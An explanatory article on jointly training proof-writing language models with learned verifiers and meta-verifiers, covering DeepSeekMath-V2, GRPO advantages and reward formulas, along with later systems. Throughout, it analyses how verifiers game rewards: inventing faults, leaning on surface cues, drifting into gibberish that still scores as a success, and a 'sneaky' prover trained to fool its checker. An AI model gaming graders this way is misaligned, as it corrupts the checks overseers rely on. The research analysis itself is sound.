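# Jointly training proof generators with learned verifiers and meta-verifiers

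## Why proofs need a learned checker

Large language models write mathematical proofs in the same mixture of prose and symbols that mathematicians use. Researchers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's proofs. The model writes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. A second language model, trained to grade proofs, can provide the reward.

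The proof generator is the model that writes proofs, and the verifier is the model that grades them. The verifier's written analysis of a proof, including any alleged faults, is the critique. A verifier can wrongly pass a flawed proof (a false accept) or fail a sound one (a false reject). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete system of this kind, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

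### Rewarding the final answer

The usual reward in mathematics is far simpler than a learned verifier. A short program compares the model's final answer with the known answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues report that within about a year, this method brought models close to the maximum score on AIME and HMMT, two American contests scored mostly on final answers.

One example is the problem of finding the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The answer is 6. A sound solution factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is always divisible by 6 because three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3 and an even number. It also shows that no larger number works, because the expression equals 6 when n = 2. A poor solution computes 6, 24, 60 and 120 for n from 2 to 5, finds that 6 is the largest number dividing all four, and stops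 without ruling out an exception at a larger n, such as 1,000,003. Both solutions earn the full reward when only the final answer is checked.

When the task is to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every n, there is no final answer to compare, because every submission ends with the statement given in the problem. Much of mathematics is like this. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved conjectures, the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement and can't be settled by finding a number or object that can be checked.

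*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) examined whole solutions to olympiad problems and found that models from early 2025 sometimes reached right answers through fallacious steps. Proof by example, the flaw in the poor solution above, was more common in problems with a final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that put the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning at about 16 percentage points, and finds that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. But an answer-based reward still cannot penalise the bad reasoning that remains behind right answers.

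### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeekMath-V2 and several later systems train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given problem. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same problem and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. In the notation of Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, output i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

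$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

where r̄ is the mean reward of the G outputs and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that output more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. Two brakes, a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep the steps small.

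Suppose the generator writes four proofs and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful proof gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If all four proofs fail or all four pass, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

The same arithmetic applies when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose all four proofs are flawed and the verifier passes one of them. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and training pushes the generator toward the flawed proof with the full +1.73, as if it were sound. If the verifier passes one sound proof and one flawed one, both get +1, so training reinforces them equally. A false reject of the only sound proof gives four zeros, so the generator learns nothing from that group. If another proof in the group passes, however, the false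 reject does harm, because the sound proof gets a negative advantage. False accepts are therefore the more harmful mistake on hard problems, where sound proofs are rare.

A judge's overall accuracy can also hide how often it accepts wrong proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs for two of the hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained a critical error, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. Its accuracy was about 85%, yet its judgements would have been harmful as a training reward because every positive reward would have gone to a wrong proof. Neither putting a correct solution in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

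### The generation-verification gap

A verifier is useful only if it separates good proofs from bad better than the generator does when writing unaided. The margin by which a model is better at checking proofs than at writing them is usually called the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares the chance that a single output is correct with the chance that an output chosen by a verifier from several is correct. The gap is positive when the verifier's choice is more likely to be correct.

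Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more general definition. Let J(f) be the average true quality of what generator f writes. Now reweight those outputs by the scores of verifier g, for example by discarding everything below a threshold. The gap is the quality after reweighting minus the quality before:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here û_g is the verifier's score, a proxy for the true quality, which nobody can observe directly. The function w turns the score into a weight.

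For example, if 20 of 100 proofs are sound, and a verifier passes 90% of the sound proofs and 30% of the flawed ones, then 18 sound and 24 flawed proofs pass. The share of sound proofs rises from 20% before checking to 43% after, a gap of 23 points. A verifier that passes 90% of all proofs, sound or flawed, would let through 18 sound and 72 flawed ones. The share would stay at 20% and the gap would be zero, even though this verifier also judges 90% of the sound proofs correctly.

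If the generator improves until 80 of its 100 proofs are sound, the better of the two verifiers passes 72 sound and 6 flawed proofs. Of the proofs it passes, 92% are sound, a gain of only 12 points over the generator's 80%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the remaining flaws are no harder to spot than the old ones.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on school and competition problems with known answers. The gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator. When a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered output, the gap fell to roughly zero within a few rounds. Some small models, such as Llama-2 7B, showed almost no positive gap even before this training. The models are old and the exact figures will not carry over, but the direction is consistent with the arithmetic, since a generator that improves against a fixed verifier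 has less and less to learn from it. A gap also does not exist by default. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which generation outpaced verification, and a result that the assumption of a gap becomes fragile when verifiers are imperfect.

Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often judged proofs with obvious logical flaws to be valid, and they name the lack of a generation-verification gap as the obstacle to further progress. A reward for final answers doesn't score a model's judgements about proofs, so the model can earn full reward without ever finding an error. The same training also reinforces bad arguments that reach the right number, which is unlikely to help the model reject such arguments later.

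Other studies also find that model judges lean toward approval. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an algebra problem whose statement is false. Human graders gave the submitted "proofs" zero, while model judges gave credit for the invented mathematics.

Language models do not always lean toward accepting proofs, though, because a strict rule for combining their judgements can produce more false rejects than false accepts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) accepted a proof only if all three judgements were passes. On 1,000 proofs, this rule produced 45 false accepts and 76 false rejects against human grades. Of the 45 false accepts, 32 were near misses, with human grades of 4 or 5 out of 7.

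### Why not use a formal checker?

Lean is a programming language in which both a theorem's statement and its proof are code. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every logical step and almost never accepts an invalid proof. If the code compiles without placeholders, the formal proof establishes the formal statement, barring a bug in Lean itself (it had one in 2026). Many models that write Lean train directly on the result of this check.

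Formal checking used to take too much work for most mathematics, but that can no longer be the argument for learned verifiers. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system that wrote Lean proofs for 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. They chose Lean because proofs in ordinary language need expensive expert review. By November, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model could verify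 their own papers.

Checking a written proof in Lean depends on translating it faithfully. According to *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026), a faithful Lean version must compile, have no gaps, state the same theorem, and follow the same argument. Lean certifies the first two, but a judge must decide whether the theorem and the argument are still the same.

Lean code sometimes misstates a theorem or leaves it out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the variables to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

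A changed argument matters more for training. An AI that translates a flawed proof into Lean may repair the bad step without reporting it. The code then compiles and the theorem is true, but the generator's proof is still wrong. A generator rewarded for code that compiles would get full credit for an argument that another program had fixed. Jana and colleagues know of no reliable check against this, because the existing methods use language models as judges, which brings back the problem that Lean was supposed to remove.

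A failed check is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that Lean may fail to certify an answer because the answer is wrong, or because the translation or the search for a formal proof broke down. Breakdowns are still common in advanced mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 Lean tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the field of mathematics than on building the definitions and lemmas that Lean's library lacks.

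Formalising proofs is also expensive. The best combination that Jana and colleagues tested produced a correct formalisation for 79.8% of their theorems within four attempts, at $1.55 per attempt. DeepSeek's training set had 17,503 problems. At that price, trying once to formalise each of four proofs per problem would cost about $109,000 and leave many of the proofs undecided. A large laboratory could pay that, and olympiad proofs may be cheaper to translate, but a learned verifier reads the proof as written and always returns a score.

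So researchers still train learned verifiers. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) uses GRPO to train one for proofs in ordinary language, and accepts a proof only if it passes each of eight separate readings.

### An earlier version: prover-verifier games

Training a writer and a checker against each other predates DeepSeekMath-V2. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried it at OpenAI on school arithmetic problems, building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. They first trained a model on final answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but human contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

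They then alternated between training a verifier and training the writer, which they called the prover. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check, although their accuracy stayed below that of the model trained on answers alone. The trainers relied on known answers to identify wrong solutions, but for proofs those labels have to come from another source.

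### Once round the loop

In DeepSeekMath-V2, mathematicians score a starting set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier learns to match their scores.

The generator then receives a problem, such as proving that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, and writes a group of proofs. After each proof, it critiques and scores its own work. Suppose one proof tests n up to 10 and concludes that the pattern always holds, while another uses the fact that n³ − n is a product of three consecutive integers. The verifier reads each proof without a reference solution, writes a critique, and gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. GRPO converts these scores, together with a smaller reward for accurate self-assessment, into advantages.

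A verifier rewarded only for the right score can correctly give the ten-case proof a 0 while citing a fault that isn't in the proof. A meta-verifier therefore reads the verifier's critique and judges whether the faults it names are real and justify the score. That judgement is part of the verifier's reward.

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and a single reading is more likely to miss them. The system then collects many independent critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks the faults they report. If it confirms enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the label is 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. The newly labelled proofs are used to train a better verifier, which scores the next generation of proofs. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced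 human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

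## Training a verifier to find faults and score proofs

The loop can't start until a verifier can tell good proofs from bad, and DeepSeek's first verifier learned to do this from proofs scored by people. Shao and colleagues took 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post and discuss contest problems. They gave priority to olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof.

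The team used an existing DeepSeek reasoning model to write proofs for marking. The model had not been trained to prove theorems, and its attempts were terse and error-prone, so the team prompted it to revise each proof over several rounds. This probably made the training data more useful, because a verifier can't reject a full-length proof merely for being sketchy. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, covering algebra, number theory and other kinds of problem.

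### One rubric for every problem

The mathematicians and the verifier score proofs 1, 0.5 or 0 using the same general rubric, with no marking scheme for individual problems. A proof gets 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap, or if it doesn't address the problem. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it cannot get 1.

The rule about published results is strict, but it prevents a proof from citing a convenient theorem in place of an argument. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects model-written proofs that rely on theorems that are hard to trace and may not exist. One proof cites "a theorem by E.J. Cohn" that states almost exactly the required result.

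The middle grade is useful because graders often disagree about how much detail a proof needs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real error. With only two grades, a proof faulted for such an omission gets no credit.

DeepSeek prompts the verifier to go through the proof's key steps and any others it found doubtful. The verifier must explain why each step is right or wrong and how any error affects the rest of the proof, and then give a score.

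### What the reward asks for

Suppose mathematicians gave a proof the score s, and the verifier's critique ends with the score s′. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The format reward is 1 if the response contains two fixed phrases, one to open the evaluation and one to introduce a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. It is multiplied by the reward for the score's accuracy, so a correct score in the wrong format gets 0. In the right format, a score gets 0.5 if it is one grade off and 0 if it is two grades off.

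What this asks of an uncertain verifier follows from the formula. It is a derivation, not something that Shao and colleagues report finding. Take a set of proofs that the verifier cannot tell apart, and let p₁, p₀.₅ and p₀ be the shares that deserve each score. These shares are the verifier's beliefs, in the only sense needed here. The average reward for each possible report is

$$\begin{aligned}
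\text{report } 1: &\quad p_1 + \tfrac12 p_{0.5}\\
\text{report } 0.5: &\quad \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p_{0.5}\\
\text{report } 0: &\quad p_0 + \tfrac12 p_{0.5}
\end{aligned}$$

The last term is the same in all three lines, so the best report depends only on which of p₁, one half and p₀ is largest. The verifier should report 1 if it gives a probability above 50% that the proof deserves 1, report 0 if it gives a probability above 50% that the proof deserves 0, and report 0.5 otherwise. This report is the median of its probability distribution over scores. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) states the general result that absolute error is consistent for the median and squared error for the mean.

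A verifier that is 60% sure a proof is correct and 40% sure it is worthless gets the highest average reward by reporting 1. That reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the middle grade and 0.4 for a zero. If the reward used squared error instead, the middle grade would be the best report, with an average reward of 0.75.

DeepSeek's score reward penalizes passing a worthless proof and failing a perfect one equally, although false accepts do more damage on hard problems. If a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, the verifier does best to report 1, which would give the generator full marks. If scoring too high were penalized nine times as heavily as scoring too low, the verifier would do best to report 1 only when at least 90% sure that the proof is perfect.

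The formula also makes a score of 0.5 ambiguous. A verifier that gives 45% to "perfect", 45% to "worthless" and 10% to "minor errors" should report 0.5, even though it considers that grade the least likely to be right. The score alone doesn't distinguish a nearly finished proof from one that the verifier couldn't assess. (All of this assumes that training maximises the average reward. GRPO does so only roughly, since it rescales each group, so the real threshold may not sit at exactly one half.)

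### The right score for a fault that isn't there

The reward does not depend on whether the critique is true, so a verifier can invent a fault in a flawed proof and still earn full reward, as Shao and colleagues recognised.

The following proof that there are infinitely many primes contains a slip. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it is a new prime, and no finite list is complete. The proof is wrong to call the result prime, since it may not be. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. But the result's prime factors are never on the list, so the proof can be fixed in one line, and a mathematician might well give it 0.5.

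Here are four critiques the verifier might write, with their rewards and the advantages that GRPO would compute from them:

| Critique | Score given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the result need not be prime | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| Objects that a prime on the list might divide the result (it can't) | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| Points out that the result need not be prime, but calls this fatal | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
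| Finds no fault | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Training reinforces invented objections as strongly as valid ones. A critique that finds a real mistake but judges it too harshly is rewarded no more than one that misses the mistake.

A verifier like this might still give the generator useful scores, but nobody could use its critiques to repair a proof. Because it can earn its reward without finding real faults, it may also learn to base its scores on something other than the mathematics.

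A verifier can learn from many other cues. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tested this on the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text predicted 75% of the test grades correctly. An even cruder rule failed any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and passed the rest only if they contained a row of three hyphens. It predicted 65% correctly, more than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often write bad geometry proofs, and because the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with hyphens.

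The same team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on these grades, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. With one of the prompts they tried, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a harder set of contest proofs. They also tested the model on solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of them right and half wrong. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer barely moved, from 60% to 63%, while the share of right-answer solutions that the model accepted fell from 67% to 17%. Some of the right-answer solutions it rejected may have deserved rejection for bad reasoning. But if the model had become better at mathematics, wrong answers should also have made up a clearly smaller share of the solutions it accepted. The team suspects that training mostly taught the model to be stricter and to notice missing justifications.

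*AdvancedMathBench* directly measures how often verifiers reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Experts annotated the errors in 888 model-written proofs, and another model checked whether each verifier's explanation matched the experts' annotations. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across 11 model configurations was 12.3 percentage points. Incomplete explanations include those that missed some of the errors, so not all of these cases involve invented faults.

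The same project compared two rewards for training a verifier. Rewarding only the verdict raised the share of invalid proofs that the model rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%, and rewarding the explanation as well raised it to 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the extra gain is four or five proofs at most. The verdict-only reward clearly taught the model something, even if part of what it learned was to reject more proofs in general, since the share of valid proofs accepted fell by about ten percentage points under both rewards.

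### Paying for the fault as well as the verdict

DeepSeek addressed this by having a meta-verifier check the critiques. *MaxProof*, a 2026 post about how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model, describes a more direct approach, which gives the verifier a list of known errors to match. MiniMax avoided training on verdicts alone because it thought the model might learn to classify proofs from surface patterns without learning to read them.

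MiniMax calls the resulting model the Verifier Expert. It writes a step-by-step assessment, lists specific errors, and chooses one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors or fundamentally wrong. Its reward is

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{error}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where the first term measures whether the listed errors match the known ones in meaning, and the second whether the verdict is right. If each term is simply 0 or 1, the four critiques of the primes proof would earn 1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The invented objection now earns less than the harsh but truthful critique, so the two have changed places.

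MiniMax took the known errors and the verdicts from the system that had scored its generator's proofs earlier in training, rather than from mathematicians. In that system, several frontier models scored each proof and the lowest score counted. Two of the four verdicts, "no errors" and "has errors", made up about 65% of the data, so MiniMax balanced the classes to keep the verifier from neglecting the other two.

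This reward depends on the accuracy of the earlier judges. A verifier gets no credit for finding an error they missed, and it earns most of its reward by repeating one they reported by mistake. Taking the lowest of several scores makes missed errors less likely but false ones more likely, because the harshest judge's score is used even when it is wrong.

MiniMax's post has no separate accuracy figure for the Verifier Expert. The accompanying paper, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports a score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A merged model earned that score using a long search, and it had also learned to write and repair proofs, so we can't tell from the score how much the error-matching reward contributed.

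*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights but includes a controlled test. Its known errors come from Lean. A model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code works. Lean then checks the code, and another model discards proofs that failed only because of the formal syntax. The first failing step and everything after it are labelled incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

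The verifier reads only the prose and labels every step. For a flawed proof, it earns 0.3 for a correct verdict, plus 0.7 times the share of correct steps it labelled correct times the share of incorrect steps it labelled incorrect. Multiplying the two shares prevents the verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label. If a proof has six steps and the last two are wrong, calling every step correct earns 0, and calling every step incorrect earns only the 0.3 for the verdict. Flagging step 6 but missing step 5 earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The verifier earns 0 if its verdict contradicts its own step labels.

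A 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 held-out proofs before training and 74.7% after. Training it the same way on PRM800K, an older set of human step labels, raised the figure to 60.3%. Training on final answers left it at 48.3%, which supports DeepSeek's claim that this kind of training doesn't teach models to check proofs. The new verifier also did better than the PRM800K one on three of four outside benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 and the PRM800K verifier scored 83.0.

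But the step labels also mark some sound steps as faulty. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error, and it judged 13 of the 30 steps of each type to be sound. Most of these were correct steps whose Lean code had failed for formal reasons. The reward also depends only on the fault's location, so a verifier can flag the right step for the wrong reason and still earn the full reward.

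### More varied data, and a simpler reward

ProofVerifier, built mainly at Peking University, uses the simplest reward, which is 1 if the verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is right and 0 if it isn't. The work focused on the data. Four language models wrote new proofs for olympiad and Putnam problems, rephrased official solutions, or filled in key steps that had been blanked out. The filled-in proofs were especially useful as wrong examples because their omissions resemble those that people make.

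Three models then judged each proof, five times in all, and Yang and colleagues kept it only if all five judgements agreed. They sorted the proofs into 30 batches by source, writing method and model, and checked a sample from each by hand. They threw out any batch in which the models' labels agreed too rarely with the human ones. They kept 18 batches, with an average agreement of 94.3%. Adding official solutions, student work and some deliberately empty answers brought the total to 20,904 labelled proofs. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for marking everything by hand.

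The unanimity filter removes the proofs that models disagree about, which are probably the ones a verifier most needs to train on. It also can't catch an error that all three models miss. But the test set includes disputed proofs, so the filter doesn't inflate the reported accuracy.

On 238 human-labeled test proofs, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.6% to 76.8% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 72.5% to 82.4%. The larger model also rose from 70.2% to 81.3% on OPC, so the gains aren't confined to the team's own test. An earlier verifier that other researchers trained on about 3,000 OPC proofs transferred less well. It scored 82.0% on OPC but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' proofs, below the untrained model both teams started from.

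Variety in the data seems to matter a good deal. When the team dropped the different writing methods, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 69.9%, lower than before any training. That experiment also removed two-thirds of the data, so the smaller quantity may also explain the drop.

Accuracy again makes the verifier look better than it is. Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 flawed test proofs into three types of error and gave the smaller model's accuracy on each. The average, weighted by the number of proofs of each type, shows that the model rejected about 57% of the flawed proofs after training, up from 44% before, and still passed more than four in ten.

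### Keeping a verdict-only reward stable

Rewarding only the verdict also caused problems during training. Random guessing earns this reward about half the time, so the reward can reinforce bad habits early on, and Yang and colleagues found two such habits.

One concerned length. At first the verifier tended to accept proofs, and its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections, because explaining a flaw takes space. Standard GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so each token of a short response counts for more. Training therefore amplified the short acceptances, until the verifier wrote almost no reasoning at all while its reward still looked healthy. A variant called DAPO gives every token the same weight, and there the verifier became long-winded and repetitive. Balanced token weighting mixes the two. For response i, of length |oᵢ| in a group of G, each token gets the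 weight

$$w_i = \frac{0.6}{G\,|o_i|} + \frac{0.4}{\sum_j |o_j|}$$

Suppose a group contains a 200-token acceptance and an 1,800-token rejection. GRPO splits the weight 50–50 between them and DAPO splits it 10–90. The balanced version gives 34% to the acceptance and 66% to the rejection.

The other habit was writing gibberish. In one example, the verifier wrote repeatedly about how to format its answer, stated that step 4 had an "incorrect derivation" without identifying it, and ended with the right verdict. The reward function scored this output as a success. In the runs the team inspected, the verifier's output often degenerated within 5 to 10 training steps after such text appeared.

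The fluency judge, another language model, was meant to stop this. It checks for repetition, loops, stray comments and abrupt conclusions, and any response it flags earns no reward. During one stretch of training it flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses, and in manual checks it was about 96% accurate on both good and bad text. With both fixes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

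The fluency judge doesn't check the mathematics, so it leaves DeepSeek's loophole open. One critique that Yang and colleagues present as a success concerns a proof about a game in which two players write S or O on a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to spell SOS wins. The proof includes the unproved claim that the second player can always set a "trap" (an S, two empty squares and another S). The trained verifier correctly rejects the proof and identifies this gap, but it also wrongly lists "trap" as undefined. A verdict-only reward doesn't penalize that error.

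## Meta-verification: checking the verifier's critiques

DeepSeek addresses invented faults with a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof, the critique and written rules for judging critiques. It then lists anything wrong with the critique and scores its quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.

Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier in much the same way as the verifier. They had mathematicians grade critiques written by the verifier they had trained on scores alone. The meta-verifier then learned to match their grades, with the same kinds of reward for format and score. The paper doesn't report how many critiques the mathematicians graded.

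### A third factor in the reward

DeepSeek then went back to the verifier and trained it with a new reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The new factor is the meta-verifier's quality score. Because the three factors are multiplied, an accurate score prediction can't make up for a worthless critique.

For example, the flawed proof that there are infinitely many primes deserves 0.5, because its only error is calling a number prime when the number only needs to have a new prime factor. Suppose the verifier gives the proof 0.5, but its critique says that a prime on the list might divide the number. Without the third factor, this critique would earn a reward of 1. The meta-verifier can refute the objection in one line, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1. The third factor is then 0, which makes the reward 0.

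Here are the same four critiques as before, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly:

| Critique | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the number need not be prime | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.52 |
| Objects that a prime on the list might divide the number (it can't) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Points out that the number need not be prime, but calls this fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.51 |
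| Finds no fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.17 |

The critique with the invented objection drops from joint best to worst, as DeepSeek intended. But the critique that finds nothing now scores higher than the one that finds the real slip and judges it too harshly, whereas the two tied under the old reward. Training on this group would make the verifier slightly more likely to miss the slip.

DeepSeek trained the improved verifier on expert grades of both proofs and critiques, so a single model can evaluate either. Later stages use it to check the generator's self-assessments and to label new proofs.

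### What the meta-verifier checks

Under DeepSeek's prompt, the meta-verifier checks whether the critique describes the proof accurately, whether the faults it names are valid, whether its wording is correct, and whether the score it gives the proof fits those faults. The validity of the faults matters most. A critique gets 0 if every fault it names is invalid and 0.5 if only some are invalid. It gets 1 if all the faults are valid or it names none, but a wording error or a score that doesn't fit the faults lowers this to 0.5.

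Under the wording rules, if one step of a proof is wrong, a critique may describe later conclusions as not rigorously shown, but not as false. A critique of the primes proof would lose half its reward for concluding that there are finitely many primes.

The meta-verifier does not penalize a critique for missing faults. It must ignore any part of the critique that approves of the proof, even if the approval is mistaken, and it must accept a critique that finds no faults "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

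Only the score reward penalizes the verifier for missing a fault, and only when the miss changes the score. If a proof has two unrelated fatal errors, a critique that names one of them and gives a 0 earns full reward. Someone who repaired the proof from that critique would leave the other error in place.

The middle grade is also coarse. A critique that lists nine real faults and one invented one gets 0.5, as does a critique that lists one real fault and nine invented ones, so inventing more faults after the first doesn't lower the grade. A critique that lists only real faults but contains a typo also gets 0.5.

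These rules also change the best strategy for an uncertain verifier. This follows from the formula and the prompt, though Shao and colleagues don't report it as a finding. If the verifier assigns a 60% probability to a proof being worthless and 40% to it being perfect, its best option under the score reward alone is to report 0, which earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for reporting 1.

With the meta-verifier added, if the verifier can name a real fault in a worthless proof only half the time, reporting 0 with its best guess at the fault earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Reporting 0 without naming a fault also earns 0.3, because the meta-verifier gives 0.5 when the score doesn't fit the empty list of faults. Reporting 1 with no faults still earns 0.4. The verifier therefore gets the highest reward by passing a proof that it estimates is probably worthless.

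In this example, the verifier should reject the proof only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the proof is worthless. Without the meta-verifier, the threshold was one half. The threshold would stay at one half if the verifier could always identify the error, so the increase affects the proofs whose errors are hardest to locate, which are also the ones the verifier is most likely to accept wrongly.

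NVIDIA has reused these rules in a more limited way. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. They used an almost identical prompt to generate 52,016 worked examples of meta-verification, about an eighth of one model's fine-tuning examples. The meta-verifier provided text for the model to imitate rather than a reward, and the system didn't use it when searching for proofs. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of those examples.

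### From 0.85 to 0.96

The main evidence for DeepSeek's meta-verifier is that, on proofs held out from training, the mean quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

This change is larger than it may look. The share of imperfect critiques fell from 30% to 8% if each of them scored 0.5, or from 15% to 4% if each scored 0. The averages also include critiques that name no faults, which normally score 1 automatically. If those made up half of the total both times, the average for the other half rose from 0.70 to 0.92.

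But the meta-verifier itself gave these quality scores. DeepSeek had just trained the verifier to score well with this meta-verifier, so we would expect higher scores whether or not the critiques became more accurate. Using proofs that were new to the verifier rules out simple memorisation of the training proofs, but it doesn't remove this problem. If the meta-verifier tends to accept a certain kind of false objection, the verifier could learn to make that objection more often, and the average score would still rise.

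The steady accuracy of the proof scores is somewhat reassuring, because a verifier that had simply stopped naming faults would have passed many more flawed proofs and probably become less accurate. But Shao and colleagues don't report false accepts and false rejects separately, so a modest shift toward leniency could go unnoticed in the overall accuracy. They also don't report results for a generator trained with a verifier but no meta-verifier, so readers can't tell how much of the final system's success depends on the meta-verifier.

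An independent test would need flawed proofs whose faults experts had already marked. The verifiers from before and after training with the meta-verifier would both critique these proofs. Mathematicians who didn't know which verifier had written which critique would then count the real faults found, the real faults missed and the faults invented. A third verifier, trained for just as long without the meta-verifier, would show whether extra training alone had produced the gain.

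In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study with several of these features, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques without knowing who or what had written them, but they could see the description of the planted bug.

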